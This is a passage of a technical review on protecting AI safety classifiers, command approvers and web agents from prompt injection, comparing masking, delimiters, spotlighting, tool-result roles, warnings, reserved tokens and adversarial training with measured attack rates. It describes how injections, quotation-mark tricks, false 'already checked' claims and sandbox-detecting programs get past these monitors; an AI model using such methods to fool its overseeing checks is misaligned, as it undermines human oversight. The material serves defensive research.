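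The researchers tested CAPER on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 shell tasks in which an ordinary development request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. For YoloFS-Ext, they built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a project tool that also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each of these tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the command in the safe version is a false alarm.

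| | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the benchmark's own program | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks and in the same share of their safe counterparts. The researchers ran its classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the test does not measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it. But a better model would still have trouble telling the two kinds of task apart, because the commands were identical and nothing else in the classifier's input distinguished the tasks.

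The agent also safely completed fewer SABER tasks with CAPER (48.6%) than with no approval (57.4%). It declined or paused more often with CAPER, so the total share of safe outcomes was about the same.

To test whether restoring the removed text would help as much as the report, the researchers varied what the same approver read on YoloFS-Ext. The full conversation included shortened tool outputs.

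| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the effects report | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and effects report only | 1.0% | 0% |

Adding the conversation reduced harm, but mostly because the approver blocked more actions overall, including more of the safe twins. The predictions came from a model that read the command and the files it referred to without running anything. Giving the approver these predictions prevented slightly more harm than giving it the report, but it still blocked most of the safe twins. The approver could tell dangerous tools from harmless ones only when it was given the observed effects.

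The last row is the most encouraging for source removal, because the approver did not need the conversation and its untrusted text when it had the report. The difference between 1.0% and 7.8% is seven tasks, and each system ran each task only once, so some of the difference may be chance. The benchmark also favours a short input, because the damaged file is never related to the user's request. If a user had asked the agent to delete files, the approver would need to read that message to judge the same effects correctly. A sensible input would therefore combine the user's messages, the command and the report, much like auto mode's transcript with the report added.

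The report helped a weaker approver less, since an accurate account of what happened is of limited use to a model that cannot judge whether it was acceptable. The report cut that approver's false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

The approver's median decision took 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 seconds without it. The sandbox added a further delay, which was longer for blocked commands (about 1.5 seconds) because CAPER has to restore the snapshot. Each SABER task cost 1.9 cents with the report and 1.7 cents without it.

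CAPER can undo changes only inside the container. A command that has to send a real request, such as one that updates a remote database, cannot run there normally, and a deployment would have to route its traffic to a stand-in server. The report also covers only a single run, and a hostile program could detect the sandbox and run harmlessly, or wait until a later run to do damage.

Some untrusted text also gets into the report, because an attacker can choose file names and the contents of a changed file. CAPER tells the approver to treat everything in the report as evidence and not to follow instructions in it. The researchers did not test CAPER against an attacker who had adapted to it, so its low rates of harm apply to programs that did not try to deceive the approver.

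## Masking quoted passages inside a text

When the abusive words are in the forum post itself, an operator cannot remove the post from the classifier's input, because the classifier has to judge it. Quoted-text masking hides only the passages within a text that the author presents as someone else's words, and leaves the author's own words, called the frame here, for the classifier.

### From quotation to placeholder

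The procedure has four steps:

1. A program finds the quoted passages. It can look for quotation marks, block quotes, code blocks, or the ">" signs that email programs put in front of earlier messages. Some applications also record which text an author inserted with a "quote" button.
2. The program replaces each passage with a placeholder that gives its type and length, such as "[quoted message, 212 characters]".
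3. The classifier judges what remains. Its policy has to explain the placeholders, because otherwise the classifier might treat one as an attempt to conceal something.
4. The program decides what to do with the hidden passages, which nobody has judged yet.

The placeholder should contain no words from the passage. The program should also alter any imitation placeholder the author typed, so that the classifier can rely on the real ones.

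For the forum member who reports an abusive message, the steps look like this:

```
post   = her complaint, with the abusive message in quotation marks
masked = post

spans = find_quotations(post)
for each span in spans:
    label  = "[quoted message, " + length(span) + " characters]"
    masked = replace(masked, span, label)

verdict = classify(policy, masked)

if verdict is "block":
    hold the post
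else if spans is empty:
    publish the post
else:
    publish the post with each quotation folded away
    send each quotation to a moderator
```

The classifier receives a request for help followed by a placeholder, and should allow the post. Readers have to click to open the quotation, and a moderator can act against whoever sent the message. The forum could also show the quotation to moderators only. Publishing the quotation in full is riskier, because other members would read text that no classifier has checked.

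Masking the quoted messages in a complaint prevents any instructions inside them from reaching the classifier. Without masking, an abuser could include a sentence in his messages that makes a classifier block any complaint quoting them. Masking also prevents the classifier from mistaking the complaint for abuse, because the abusive words are no longer in its input.

There is little direct evidence for either benefit. The studies described below either measured how classifiers treat unmasked quotations or used masks to protect something other than a safety classifier. None tested quotation masking with one. The first benefit follows from the procedure if the program finds the whole quotation. The size of the second depends on how often classifiers make this mistake without a mask.

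### Counter-speech and the use-mention distinction

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who writes that a colleague called her by an insult mentions the insult without using it to insult anyone. The distinction matters for counter-speech, which often repeats hateful or false statements in order to oppose them.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of counter-speech against hate as hateful, and 10.2% of counter-speech against misinformation as misinformation. They also asked the model whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. It flagged 15.8% of the counter-speech for which it answered this question incorrectly, and 4.5% of the counter-speech for which it answered correctly. Confusing use with mention therefore seems to explain many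 of the wrong flags.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 2 of the 7 texts of counter-speech against hate that contained quotation marks (28.6%) and 6 of the 83 that did not (7.2%). Gligorić and colleagues had expected a higher rate for texts with quotation marks, because people tend to quote the most severe language word for word, but with so few texts the difference could be chance. A program that masked text in quotation marks would have hidden something in only 7 of the 90 texts and could have prevented at most 2 of the 8 wrong flags. A member who pastes in a whole message may mark it more clearly, but people writing informally often leave out quotation marks.

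Changing the prompt produced a larger improvement. The new prompt included a definition of the distinction, a statement that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, examples, and a request for step-by-step reasoning. Wrong flags fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. The share of real cases the model caught also fell, from 80.0% to 77.6% for hate and from 92.0% to 89.6% for misinformation. This approach also works for passages quoted without quotation marks, and it keeps the context, but an injection inside the quotation can still reach the classifier.

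Some open models made the mistake far more often. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates on HateCheck, a public set of short test sentences, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. The table shows the share of harmless counter-speech that each model labeled hateful.

| Model | Counter-speech that quotes hate | Counter-speech that refers to hate |
|---|---|---|
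| Llama 3 | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Flan-T5 | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| Mistral | 76.6% | 42.1% |

All three did worse when the text quoted the hateful statement, so they might have benefited from a mask.

Models built for moderation still have the problem. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran HateCheck on Qwen3Guard, a family of open safety classifiers released in 2025. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged counter-speech 64–66% of the time. It also flagged 41.3% of a wider group of harmless English sentences that resemble hate, including counter-speech, negated hate and neutral mentions of minorities. The 8-billion-parameter version flagged 26.2% of these sentences. It also missed less of the hate that contained no slurs or insults (8.6%, compared with 15.0% for the smallest version), so it was better at distinguishing hate from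 harmless text, not just more lenient. PolyGuard, another open classifier of similar size, missed only 0.7% of that hate but flagged 60.7% of the harmless sentences.

These classifiers were built to judge requests to a chatbot, so forum sentences are outside their intended task. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston disclose ties to a company that develops a rival approach. None of these studies tested the largest models of 2026, which may well confuse use and mention less often. An operator can easily check a classifier for this confusion by collecting a few hundred genuine complaints and counting how many it blocks. If it blocks almost none, the only remaining reason to mask quoted passages is to protect against injection.

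Explaining a distinction in the prompt does not always help a model apply it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. Part of the difficulty is that the same sentence can be friendly or hostile depending on who wrote it, and a definition does not identify the writer. Masking quoted passages would not help either, unless the slur was in a quotation.

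### Authors who choose what to hide

The main weakness of masking is that whoever writes a post usually also types the quotation marks. If the program hides everything between them, someone can publish abuse by putting it in quotation marks after a harmless sentence, and the classifier receives only the harmless sentence.

The mask effectively exempts text from the classifier, and an attacker can trigger this exemption at will. It may exempt few of the harmful posts by ordinary users, but nearly all of those by an author who knows how it works.

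Classifiers that read the whole post are vulnerable to a milder form of this trick. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, lists hateful comments mistaken for counter-speech as a separate error type. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that an author can mention harmful language to disguise what he means. The disguise has to be convincing to fool an ordinary classifier, but if quoted passages are masked, quotation marks alone are enough.

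### Broken quotes, dependent questions and commands

A program can pair quotation marks incorrectly even when the author is honest. The straight quotation mark is the same character at the start and end of a quotation, and it also stands for inches. If a post mentions a 6" knife and then quotes a threat, a simple program pairs the inch sign with the opening quotation mark, so it masks the author's words between them and leaves the threat visible. Correctly punctuated text can also have more opening marks than closing marks, because English convention puts an opening mark before every paragraph of a quotation but a closing mark only after the last.

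If the abusive message itself contains a quotation mark, the program may end the quoted passage there and treat the rest of the message as the complainant's words. An abuser could add a quotation mark deliberately to cause this error. In an email thread, the quoted passage may contain several earlier messages, including some by the complainant. People also often type their answers between the quoted lines, and the program has to keep those answers visible.

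When the marks around quoted passages don't pair up, the safest response is to mask nothing and let the classifier read the whole text. Hiding everything after an unmatched mark would let any author conceal most of a post by typing a single mark. But masking nothing gives up both benefits of masking for that post, so an abuser can still gain something by leaving a mark unmatched in his own message.

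Sometimes the text around a quotation means very little without it. "Do you agree with this?" could accompany a recipe or a call for violence. "Answer the question below" is even harder to judge, because everything that could make the request dangerous is hidden. The classifier needs a third verdict, "depends on the hidden text", which triggers a reading of the full text. If most of an application's inputs are like this, masking only adds a wasted classifier call.

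Masking is wrong for commands, because quotation marks in a shell command group characters together and the program acts on whatever they contain. Python can take an entire program as one quoted argument, so a mask would reduce the command to the word "python" and a placeholder. In the upload example, the agent could quote both the password file's name and the outside address, and the mask would hide everything that makes the command dangerous. A quoted string that looks like plain text is no safer to mask, since the shell runs commands embedded in double quotation marks. Code blocks that a user gives to an agent need the same caution, because the user may want the agent to run them.

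### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to mask only quotations whose origin the application recorded. A forum, for example, can record which message a quotation came from when a member presses the "quote" button. The member could edit the quotation afterward, so the forum compares it with the stored original, character by character, before masking it. This prevents authors from hiding new words in a masked quotation. An author could post the words from a second account and then quote them, but if the forum reviews every post, the original must already have passed review. Private messages may never have been reviewed, so the forum has to review the original when someone quotes it.

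This check uses almost no computing power and avoids the problem of pairing quotation marks, but the forum has to build it into its software. It cannot cover text that a member retyped or copied from another site, so that text stays visible to the classifier and can still carry an injection or cause a false alarm.

A second remedy is to classify the frame and the quotation separately. An injection in the quotation can then affect only the verdict on the quotation. The difficulty is combining the two verdicts. Suppose a member of a walking group has written that she goes home along the canal at ten on Thursdays. A man she has fallen out with quotes her and adds, "Good to know. Four of us will be waiting." Her sentence is harmless and his could be about a surprise party, but together they are a threat. The table compares this post with three others, assuming a perfect classifier judges each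 part.

| Post | Frame alone | Quotation alone | Correct verdict on the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complaint that quotes an abusive message | Allow | Block | Allow |
| "Couldn't have put it better", with the same quotation | Allow | Block | Block |
| The author's own abuse in quotation marks | Allow | Block | Block |
| The quotation about the canal, with the reply | Allow | Allow | Block |

The first three posts all get the same pair of verdicts, although only the complaint should pass. The classifier can separate the complaint from the endorsement if it also reports whether the surrounding text opposes the quotation, supports it or does neither. Distinguishing the complaint from abuse that the author wrote and disguised as a quotation requires a record of where the quotation came from. Separate verdicts cannot detect the threat by the canal, because neither part is harmful alone.

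The third remedy is to classify the post twice, with and without the mask, and compare the verdicts. If both runs block the post, the forum can block it. If the classifier blocks the full post but allows the masked one, the verdict depends on the quotation, and someone has to decide whether the post is a complaint, an endorsement or a threat. If the classifier allows the full post but blocks the masked one, the quotation may have supplied innocent context, or it may contain an injection. Two "allow" verdicts do not establish that the post is harmless, because an author can put abuse and an injection in the same quotation. The mask then hides the abuse from one run, and the injection misleads the classifier in the other.

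Suppose the policy is 600 tokens long, the frame 100 and the quotation 300. One full reading takes 1,000 tokens. Classifying the parts separately takes 1,600, because the classifier reads the policy twice. Comparing verdicts takes about 1,700, because it reads the frame twice as well. If the operator caches the policy, these totals fall to about 1,000 and 1,100. Only posts with quotations need the second run, so the extra computation is modest.

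Human review can cost far more. If a tenth of 100,000 daily posts contain quotations and the two verdicts differ for 5% of those, moderators have 500 extra posts to read each day. Recording where quotations come from reduces this work because the forum can treat a verified quotation in a complaint as a mention. For most forums, it makes sense to mask quotations with recorded origins first and to compare verdicts only when the surrounding text supports the quotation or can't be understood without it.

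### Masked web pages for agents

The most complete test of masking comes from web browsing. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) hide parts of web pages from an agent that clicks and types on a user's behalf. Their system protects the agent, and they did not test it on a safety classifier.

The site's owner labels every page element that could contain other people's text, such as reviews, comments and usernames. For GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, 15–30 labelling rules per site were enough. Before the agent receives the page, a script replaces the content of each labelled element with an identifier such as "merchant-name:3". The agent can still use the menus, buttons and layout.

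If the agent needs information from a hidden element, it queries a second model that can read the element, as in the dual-LLM pattern. The agent sends the element's identifier, a question and the required answer type: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one choice from a list of at most ten. The second model writes out its reasoning before its answer, but the program discards the reasoning and passes on the answer only if it has the right type. The agent can send at most five questions about each element in a task.

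If every label is correct, no sentence written by an attacker can reach the agent, so an injection cannot give it a new goal. Nikolić and colleagues call this protection of the control flow. The second model's answers can still be false. In one of their examples, a user wants to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles", and the agent asks the second model about each hidden project name in turn. If an attacker gets that model to answer "yes" for the wrong project, the agent invites the colleague to that project instead.

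The researchers attacked an agent on GitLab using strengthened injections with 12 goals. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with masking. When the researchers deliberately left the attacked element unlabelled, 6% of attacks succeeded. The margins of error on the first two figures were about 8 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning helped. The 0% result for masking is more reliable because it follows from the design.

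On ten websites built for the study, the agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, perhaps because the agent had less clutter to read. On GitLab, agents declared 4 of the 41 kinds of task unsolvable. Three involved finding contributors' names or email addresses, and one involved changing a title in the code. All four required free text from a hidden element, which none of the permitted answer types can carry. When the researchers let the second model return text that a user had approved, the agent could do as much as without masking.

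If a site doesn't label its untrusted elements, a program has to guess the labels. Nikolić and colleagues gave a model the page's structure with each piece of text replaced by a placeholder like "[text:length:79]", so that an injection could not influence the labelling. The model missed 0% of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab.

The approach transfers only partly to moderation. An agent can often finish a task without knowing what a comment says, but a classifier has to judge it. Restricted answers also protect a classifier less. An attacker targeting an agent needs to get a sentence through, which a yes-or-no answer cannot carry, but someone who wants an abusive quotation approved needs only a "no" when the model is asked whether it is abusive. The restriction would stop the quotation from affecting the verdict on the surrounding text, but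 the verdict on the quotation would be as easy to manipulate as before.

### Masking inside the model's attention

An operator who runs the model can leave the quotation in the prompt but prevent the model from using it. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) does this with the model's attention weights, which BASIS also uses. In every layer, the method zeroes the weights from tokens outside a marked passage to tokens inside it. Some newer models also carry information forward in a running state, which has to be recomputed as if the passage were absent.

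Replacing a masked passage with different text of the same length leaves every internal value outside the passage exactly the same. Russinovich confirmed this on ten models with 0.5 to 120 billion parameters. In one check, the unmodified models could output all eight facts placed inside marked passages, while the masked models could output none. An injection in a masked passage therefore cannot influence the classifier's verdict, however well it is written.

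Masking hides a passage's content but not its position or length, so an operator who wants to hide the length has to pad passages to standard sizes. The software must also stop the hidden text from closing its own passage early, for instance by using random markers that the text's author cannot guess. If a classifier reuses intermediate results from a request in which the passage was visible, information from the passage can leak into the new verdict. An operator who compares verdicts with and without the mask therefore has to recompute everything after the start of the quotation.

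For most operators, using a placeholder is simpler than attention masking. Russinovich acknowledges that a single trusted program preparing the input can delete the text. Attention masking is more useful when the original has to stay intact, or when some requests may use a passage and others may not. He proposes using it to quarantine injected text but did not test it for this.

Masking also creates a risk that a classifier will miss a problem without any sign that it skipped text. It returns the same "allow" whether it read a passage and found nothing wrong or never read it. Russinovich measured the effect in code review, using 18 files that each had a security flaw in a marked passage. A small model flagged the flaw in 89% of the files when it could read everything, and in about 30% with the passage masked. A larger model's rate fell from 100% to 44%. Some of the remaining flags were guesses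 based on the surrounding code, or complaints that a function seemed incomplete.

An operator can reduce this risk by noting the hidden passages in the verdict, as in "allow, with one passage of 212 characters unread", so that no later program treats them as checked. The operator should also make sure that the model reads everything else. Russinovich showed that a model's supplier can secretly train it to ignore text between certain markers but otherwise behave normally. An operator who knows or suspects which markers are used can test for this by putting a harmless, unmasked fact between them and asking the model to repeat it.

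## Marking untrusted text as data while keeping it visible

Source removal and masking cannot help when the classifier has to judge the attacker's own words, as in an abusive forum post or a hijacked agent's command. That text has to stay in the prompt, but marking shows the model where it begins and ends.

A mark works only if attackers cannot imitate it and the model relies on it. Engineers have mostly worked on preventing imitation, but several marks that attackers cannot imitate still fail because they have little influence on the model.

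### Delimiters and random tags

The simplest mark is a delimiter, a string such as a tag that the program puts before and after the untrusted text without changing the text itself. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, describes typed delimiters, which also name the kind of source the text came from. If the source is unknown, the delimiter uses a general label for untrusted data instead.

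An attacker who knows or guesses the delimiter can type it too, and the model may then misjudge where the untrusted text ends. One remedy is to remove or replace the characters used in delimiters. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests stripping quotation marks and brackets from untrusted fields. This would work poorly on a forum, where a classifier may need the quotation marks to recognise that a member is reporting abuse.

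Web developers have tools that escape special characters, replacing them with harmless codes. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that Handlebars, a program for filling in templates, does this to protect web pages, and that developers who build prompts with it may assume the prompt is protected too. But HTML escaping changes only characters that matter in HTML, such as angle brackets. It leaves square brackets and colons unchanged, and a language model may treat those as structure just as readily.

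The other remedy is a random tag, a new string that the program generates for each request and includes in the delimiter. An attacker who wrote the text earlier cannot know it. For structured records, *Agent Data Injection Attacks* describes adding a random suffix to every field name and telling the model to trust only the fields that carry it. However, the model has to check the suffix itself and may not do so reliably.

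Kanwat tested these remedies against the attack that leads a safety classifier to judge a different passage from the one under review. The main test model was Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier that Mistral AI released in August 2026. Without any defence, the attack got all 75 harmful requests past it. Escaping brackets, which Kanwat had predicted would solve the problem, reduced the bypass rate only to 88%. Removing label-like text reduced it to 91%, and using a random tag reduced it to 93%.

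### Spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed marking the whole text and not just its edges. Spotlighting is Microsoft's name for three techniques:

- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, so that each word carries a mark.
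- Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read without a separate decoding step.

In each case, the system message explains the mark and forbids the model to follow instructions in the marked text.

The researchers tested these techniques on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation of one simple attack that tried to make the model answer with a single keyword. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time on summarisation. Delimiters halved this rate. In a similar comparison, datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to 0%. In question answering about a document, the attack succeeded 8% of the time with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

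Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommended it only for the most capable models of the time, such as GPT-4. Datamarking had no measurable effect on accuracy in four standard tests, including one on whether film reviews were positive. Hines and colleagues advised against relying on delimiters alone, because an attacker who learns the prompt can insert the same delimiters.

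It is less clear why datamarking works. Hines and colleagues describe datamarking as a continuous signal of where the text came from. Google tried a related method that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the method works mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that typically trigger an injection, so the model is less likely to interpret them as commands. Google's researchers therefore expected the method to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

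If Google's explanation is right, the same marks could make a moderation classifier worse at recognising slurs and threats, because they break up those words too. Neither team tested a safety classifier. The film-review result is only mildly reassuring, because a review usually expresses its attitude many times, while a single word can make a post abusive. An operator considering datamarking should first measure how much known abuse the classifier misses with and without the marks.

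### Putting the text in a tool result

Model providers already offer one way to mark text, the message role. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results, which have "no authority". Other providers train their models on similar rankings, known as an instruction hierarchy. One option is therefore to present the untrusted text as the result of a fictitious tool call, which gives it the role with the least authority.

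Gros and Gleave, who work at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, expected this to help and set out to test it in May 2026. They used three tasks in which a model judges text from someone who may want to influence the verdict:

- In binary grading, the model decides whether an answer to a school maths problem matches the reference answer. An attack succeeds if a text with no solution gets the verdict "correct".
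- In scoring, the model rates an answer from 1 to 10. An attack succeeds if it gets 5 or more.
- In pairwise comparison, the model chooses the better of two answers. An attack succeeds if it beats a real answer from OpenAI's o3-mini.

Each task's prompt had five layouts. The first put everything in a single user message. The second moved the instructions to the system message, and the third also moved the untrusted text to a mock tool result. The fourth and fifth repeated the second and third, with an added warning that the untrusted text might be adversarial and that the model should not follow any instructions in it.

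A fair comparison of defences requires attacks of similar strength, so Gros and Gleave ran the same automated search against every combination of task, model and layout. In each of seven rounds, an attacking model proposed a text, received its success rate on 20 items, and tried to improve it. Three attacking models ran six searches each. Gros and Gleave then tested the best text from each of the 18 searches on 60 new items. The table shows the average success on binary grading.

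| Model | One user message | Instructions in system message | Text in tool result | System message with warning | Tool result with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
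| Qwen3.5-Flash | 50% | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

Gros and Gleave tested how using a tool result affects attack success. For each of seven models on each of three tasks, they compared the tool layout without a warning to each of the two layouts that had neither a tool result nor a warning. They also compared the tool layout with a warning to the system layout with a warning. They excluded three of the 63 comparisons because Haiku often gave its scores in the wrong format. The tool result raised attack success in 29 of the remaining 60, lowered it in one, and made no clear difference in the other 30.

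At the 95% confidence level, chance alone would produce about three apparent differences in 60 comparisons, so the single improvement, for Gemma on binary grading, may not be real. Chance cannot plausibly explain the 29 harmful changes. These were most common in binary grading (17 of 21 comparisons), the task closest to an allow-or-block verdict, and less common in scoring (5 of 18) and pairwise comparison (7 of 21).

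With GPT-5.4, the warning cut attack success from 43% to 2% when the text was in the user message, but the rate was still 63% with the same warning when the text was in a tool result. An operator who added the tool-result wrapper as an extra precaution would have lost almost all the protection the warning gave.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed this. With no attack, every model graded at least 99.5% of answers correctly in every layout.

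### Why the wrapper can backfire

Many of the successful attacks on binary grading included a claim that the answer had already been checked. Gros and Gleave suggest that such claims are more convincing in a tool result because tool outputs are usually true during training. A search result or the output of a Python program is often a better source of facts than the user. Providers train models not to follow instructions in tool results, but a judge can also go wrong by believing a false statement. The message role has to convey both where a text came from and how far to trust it, and in this setting the two conflict.

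This explanation is speculative, since nobody varied how reliable tools were in training. It fits the finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that a text's style can outweigh its role tags, which would also make a tool tag weak protection against injection.

The study is also limited because none of its tasks was safety classification and each attack had to use one fixed text for every item. A stronger search might have raised attack success in every layout and erased the differences between them. Small changes in wording can also affect the results, and a mock tool that closely resembled the tools a model was trained on might work better.

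Most of the models also answered without extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave replayed the attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning, the success rate fell from 97% to 27% with the tool result and from 71% to 25% with a single user message. With both reasoning and the warning, the rate was 8% for the tool result and about 10% for the system layout. Reasoning removed most of the tool result's disadvantage compared with the single user message, but the replay probably understates the risk because the search had optimised the attacks against the model without reasoning.

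On the scoring task, the program that read the verdicts took the first score in the model's answer, so an attack could succeed if the model repeated the attacker's preferred score before giving its own. Gros and Gleave repeated the search with a program that took the last score. The attack success rate against Sonnet fell from 81% to 1% with a single user message, but only from 82% to 21% with the tool result. Reading the verdict from a fixed place at the end of the answer adds no overhead and may matter more than the choice of delimiter.

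Kanwat's results suggest that roles are also a weak barrier for actual safety classifiers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads its policy from the system message, to respect the instruction hierarchy. The most successful of 52 kinds of attack still made the model miss all 113 harmful items it had previously flagged. An attack that Kanwat had chosen before the test made it miss about 72% of them.

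### Written warnings and reminders

The warning in the FAR.AI study had uneven effects. Gros and Gleave made 42 comparisons of a layout with and without it. The warning clearly lowered attack success in 7 and raised it in 3, all of them on the scoring task with a tool result. It made a large difference for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet on binary grading, but not for Haiku or GPT-5.4-mini.

Qin and colleagues tested where such text should go. For each of the four tasks in their study of BASIS, they built six versions of the prompt, adding one element at a time. The table gives one BASIS probe's estimates of the average resistance of three of the six models. These estimates followed the measured attack success very closely.

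| Element added to the prompt | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (task and answer format only) | 42% | 36% | 21% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 39% | 29% | 18% |
| Tags around the text | 40% | 45% | 39% |
| A cue for the answer after the text | 41% | 51% | 46% |
| The task repeated after the text | 47% | 77% | 75% |
| A warning to ignore instructions in the text | 52% | 81% | 84% |

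Moving the instructions to the system message did not help, which agrees with the results for six of the seven models in the FAR.AI study's binary grading task. Repeating the task after the untrusted text helped most. An injection tends to work better when it is the last instruction the model reads, and with a reminder after it, it no longer is. The 32-billion-parameter model resisted the fewest attacks with the basic prompt and the most with the full one, probably because a model that is better at following instructions follows whichever ones stand out.

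For sentiment classification, Qwen3-8B resisted 457 of 500 attacks once the prompt had tags, and all 500 once it repeated the task, so a warning could not improve the result further. A moderation prompt should therefore place the text between tags in the user message, restate the question and the permitted verdicts after it, and include a short warning. These additions lengthen the prompt by perhaps a hundred tokens.

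Warning a classifier not to follow planted commands does not help when the attack text contains none. When Kanwat added such a warning to Shieldstral's policy, the bypass rate stayed the same, because the classifier had been performing its usual classification on the wrong passage rather than following a command.

### Reserved tokens

Tags and warnings are ordinary text, so an attacker can write them too. Models read text as numbers called tokens, which a program called a tokenizer assigns using a fixed vocabulary. Some vocabularies include reserved tokens, which stand for no characters. The operator's software can insert these directly, but no typed text can produce them.

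Kanwat marks the reviewed text in this way in three steps:

1. The program converts the policy and the rest of the prompt template to tokens, leaving the place for the reviewed text empty.
2. It converts the reviewed text separately, with the recognition of special tokens switched off. If the author typed the name of a special token, it becomes a run of ordinary ones.
3. It inserts the result into the template between two reserved tokens, one to open the passage and one to close it.

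This method removes nothing from the text, so it avoids the damage that stripping characters can do. StruQ, an earlier defence that separates instructions from data in a general-purpose model, uses the same idea.

The tokenizer needs checking first, because switching off special tokens does not always cover all of them. Kanwat found no special tokens that typed text could still produce on Shieldstral or the smallest Llama Guard 3. But typed text could still produce 12 of 26 added tokens on Qwen3Guard and 242 of 249 on Google's ShieldGemma, so an attacker could easily imitate a boundary made from those tokens. Operators who reach a model through an online service usually can send only text, not token numbers.

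The reserved tokens alone did not lower Shieldstral's bypass rate, which was 76.8% with them and 75.0% without them. Attackers could not imitate the boundary, but Shieldstral had not been trained on those tokens, so it had not learned to treat them as a boundary.

### Training on the most harmful part

Kanwat then trained the classifier to give a text a score at least as high as its most harmful part would get alone. Let *f*₀(*x*) be the score that the original, unchanged classifier gives to text *x*, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. If a text *c* consists of segments *s*, the training target is

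target(*c*) = max( *f*₀(*c*), max over *s* of *f*₀(*s*) ).

The scores in these three examples are invented.

| Training text | Whole text | One segment | Other segment | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful request with an attack added | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Two passages that are threatening only together | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| A harmless form with nothing added | 0.04 | – | – | 0.04 |

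In the top row, the attack lowers the score of the whole text to 0.02, and the target restores it to 0.99. The formula includes the whole text because a maximum over the parts alone would miss the threat by the canal in the middle row. If the original classifier misses that threat even in the whole text, the target stays low and training cannot help.

Training adjusts the model so that its score *p* for the whole text approaches the target *t*, by reducing the loss

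−[*t* log *p* + (1 − *t*) log(1 − *p*)].

For the attacked request, a score of 0.02 gives a loss of about 3.9, and a score of 0.99 gives about 0.06. Only the training program needs the segment boundaries, and it has them because it built the attacks. The finished classifier reads each text once, as before.

The training data contained 5,000 texts, each in its original form and in two attacked versions. It also included 1,250 harmless texts with a lot of visible structure, such as forms and chat logs, to keep the classifier from learning to flag structure itself. Training took about 17 minutes on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

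The test used attack formats and wording that were not in the training data. The bypass rate fell from 75.0% to 0.8% in one training run and 1.6% in another. Adding the reserved tokens to the trained classifier made little difference, giving a rate of 0.9%.

Training barely changed Shieldstral's performance on texts without an attack, where it caught only 47% of harmful ones. By the earlier formula for the total miss rate, about 88% of harmful texts would get past the original classifier under attack, and about 54% would get past the trained one. Kanwat's method removes most of the extra misses that the attack causes, but not the misses the classifier would make without an attack.

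The choice of training target matters because a classifier can learn to resist attacks by disregarding added text, even when that text is harmful. Kanwat also trained a version to reproduce the score of the original text alone, whatever the attacker had added. It resisted attacks almost as well, with a bypass rate of 2.1%, but flagged only 0.8% of cases where the original text was harmless and the added part was harmful. The version trained on the maximum flagged all of these cases, and at least 95.5% when the harmful passages were new to it.

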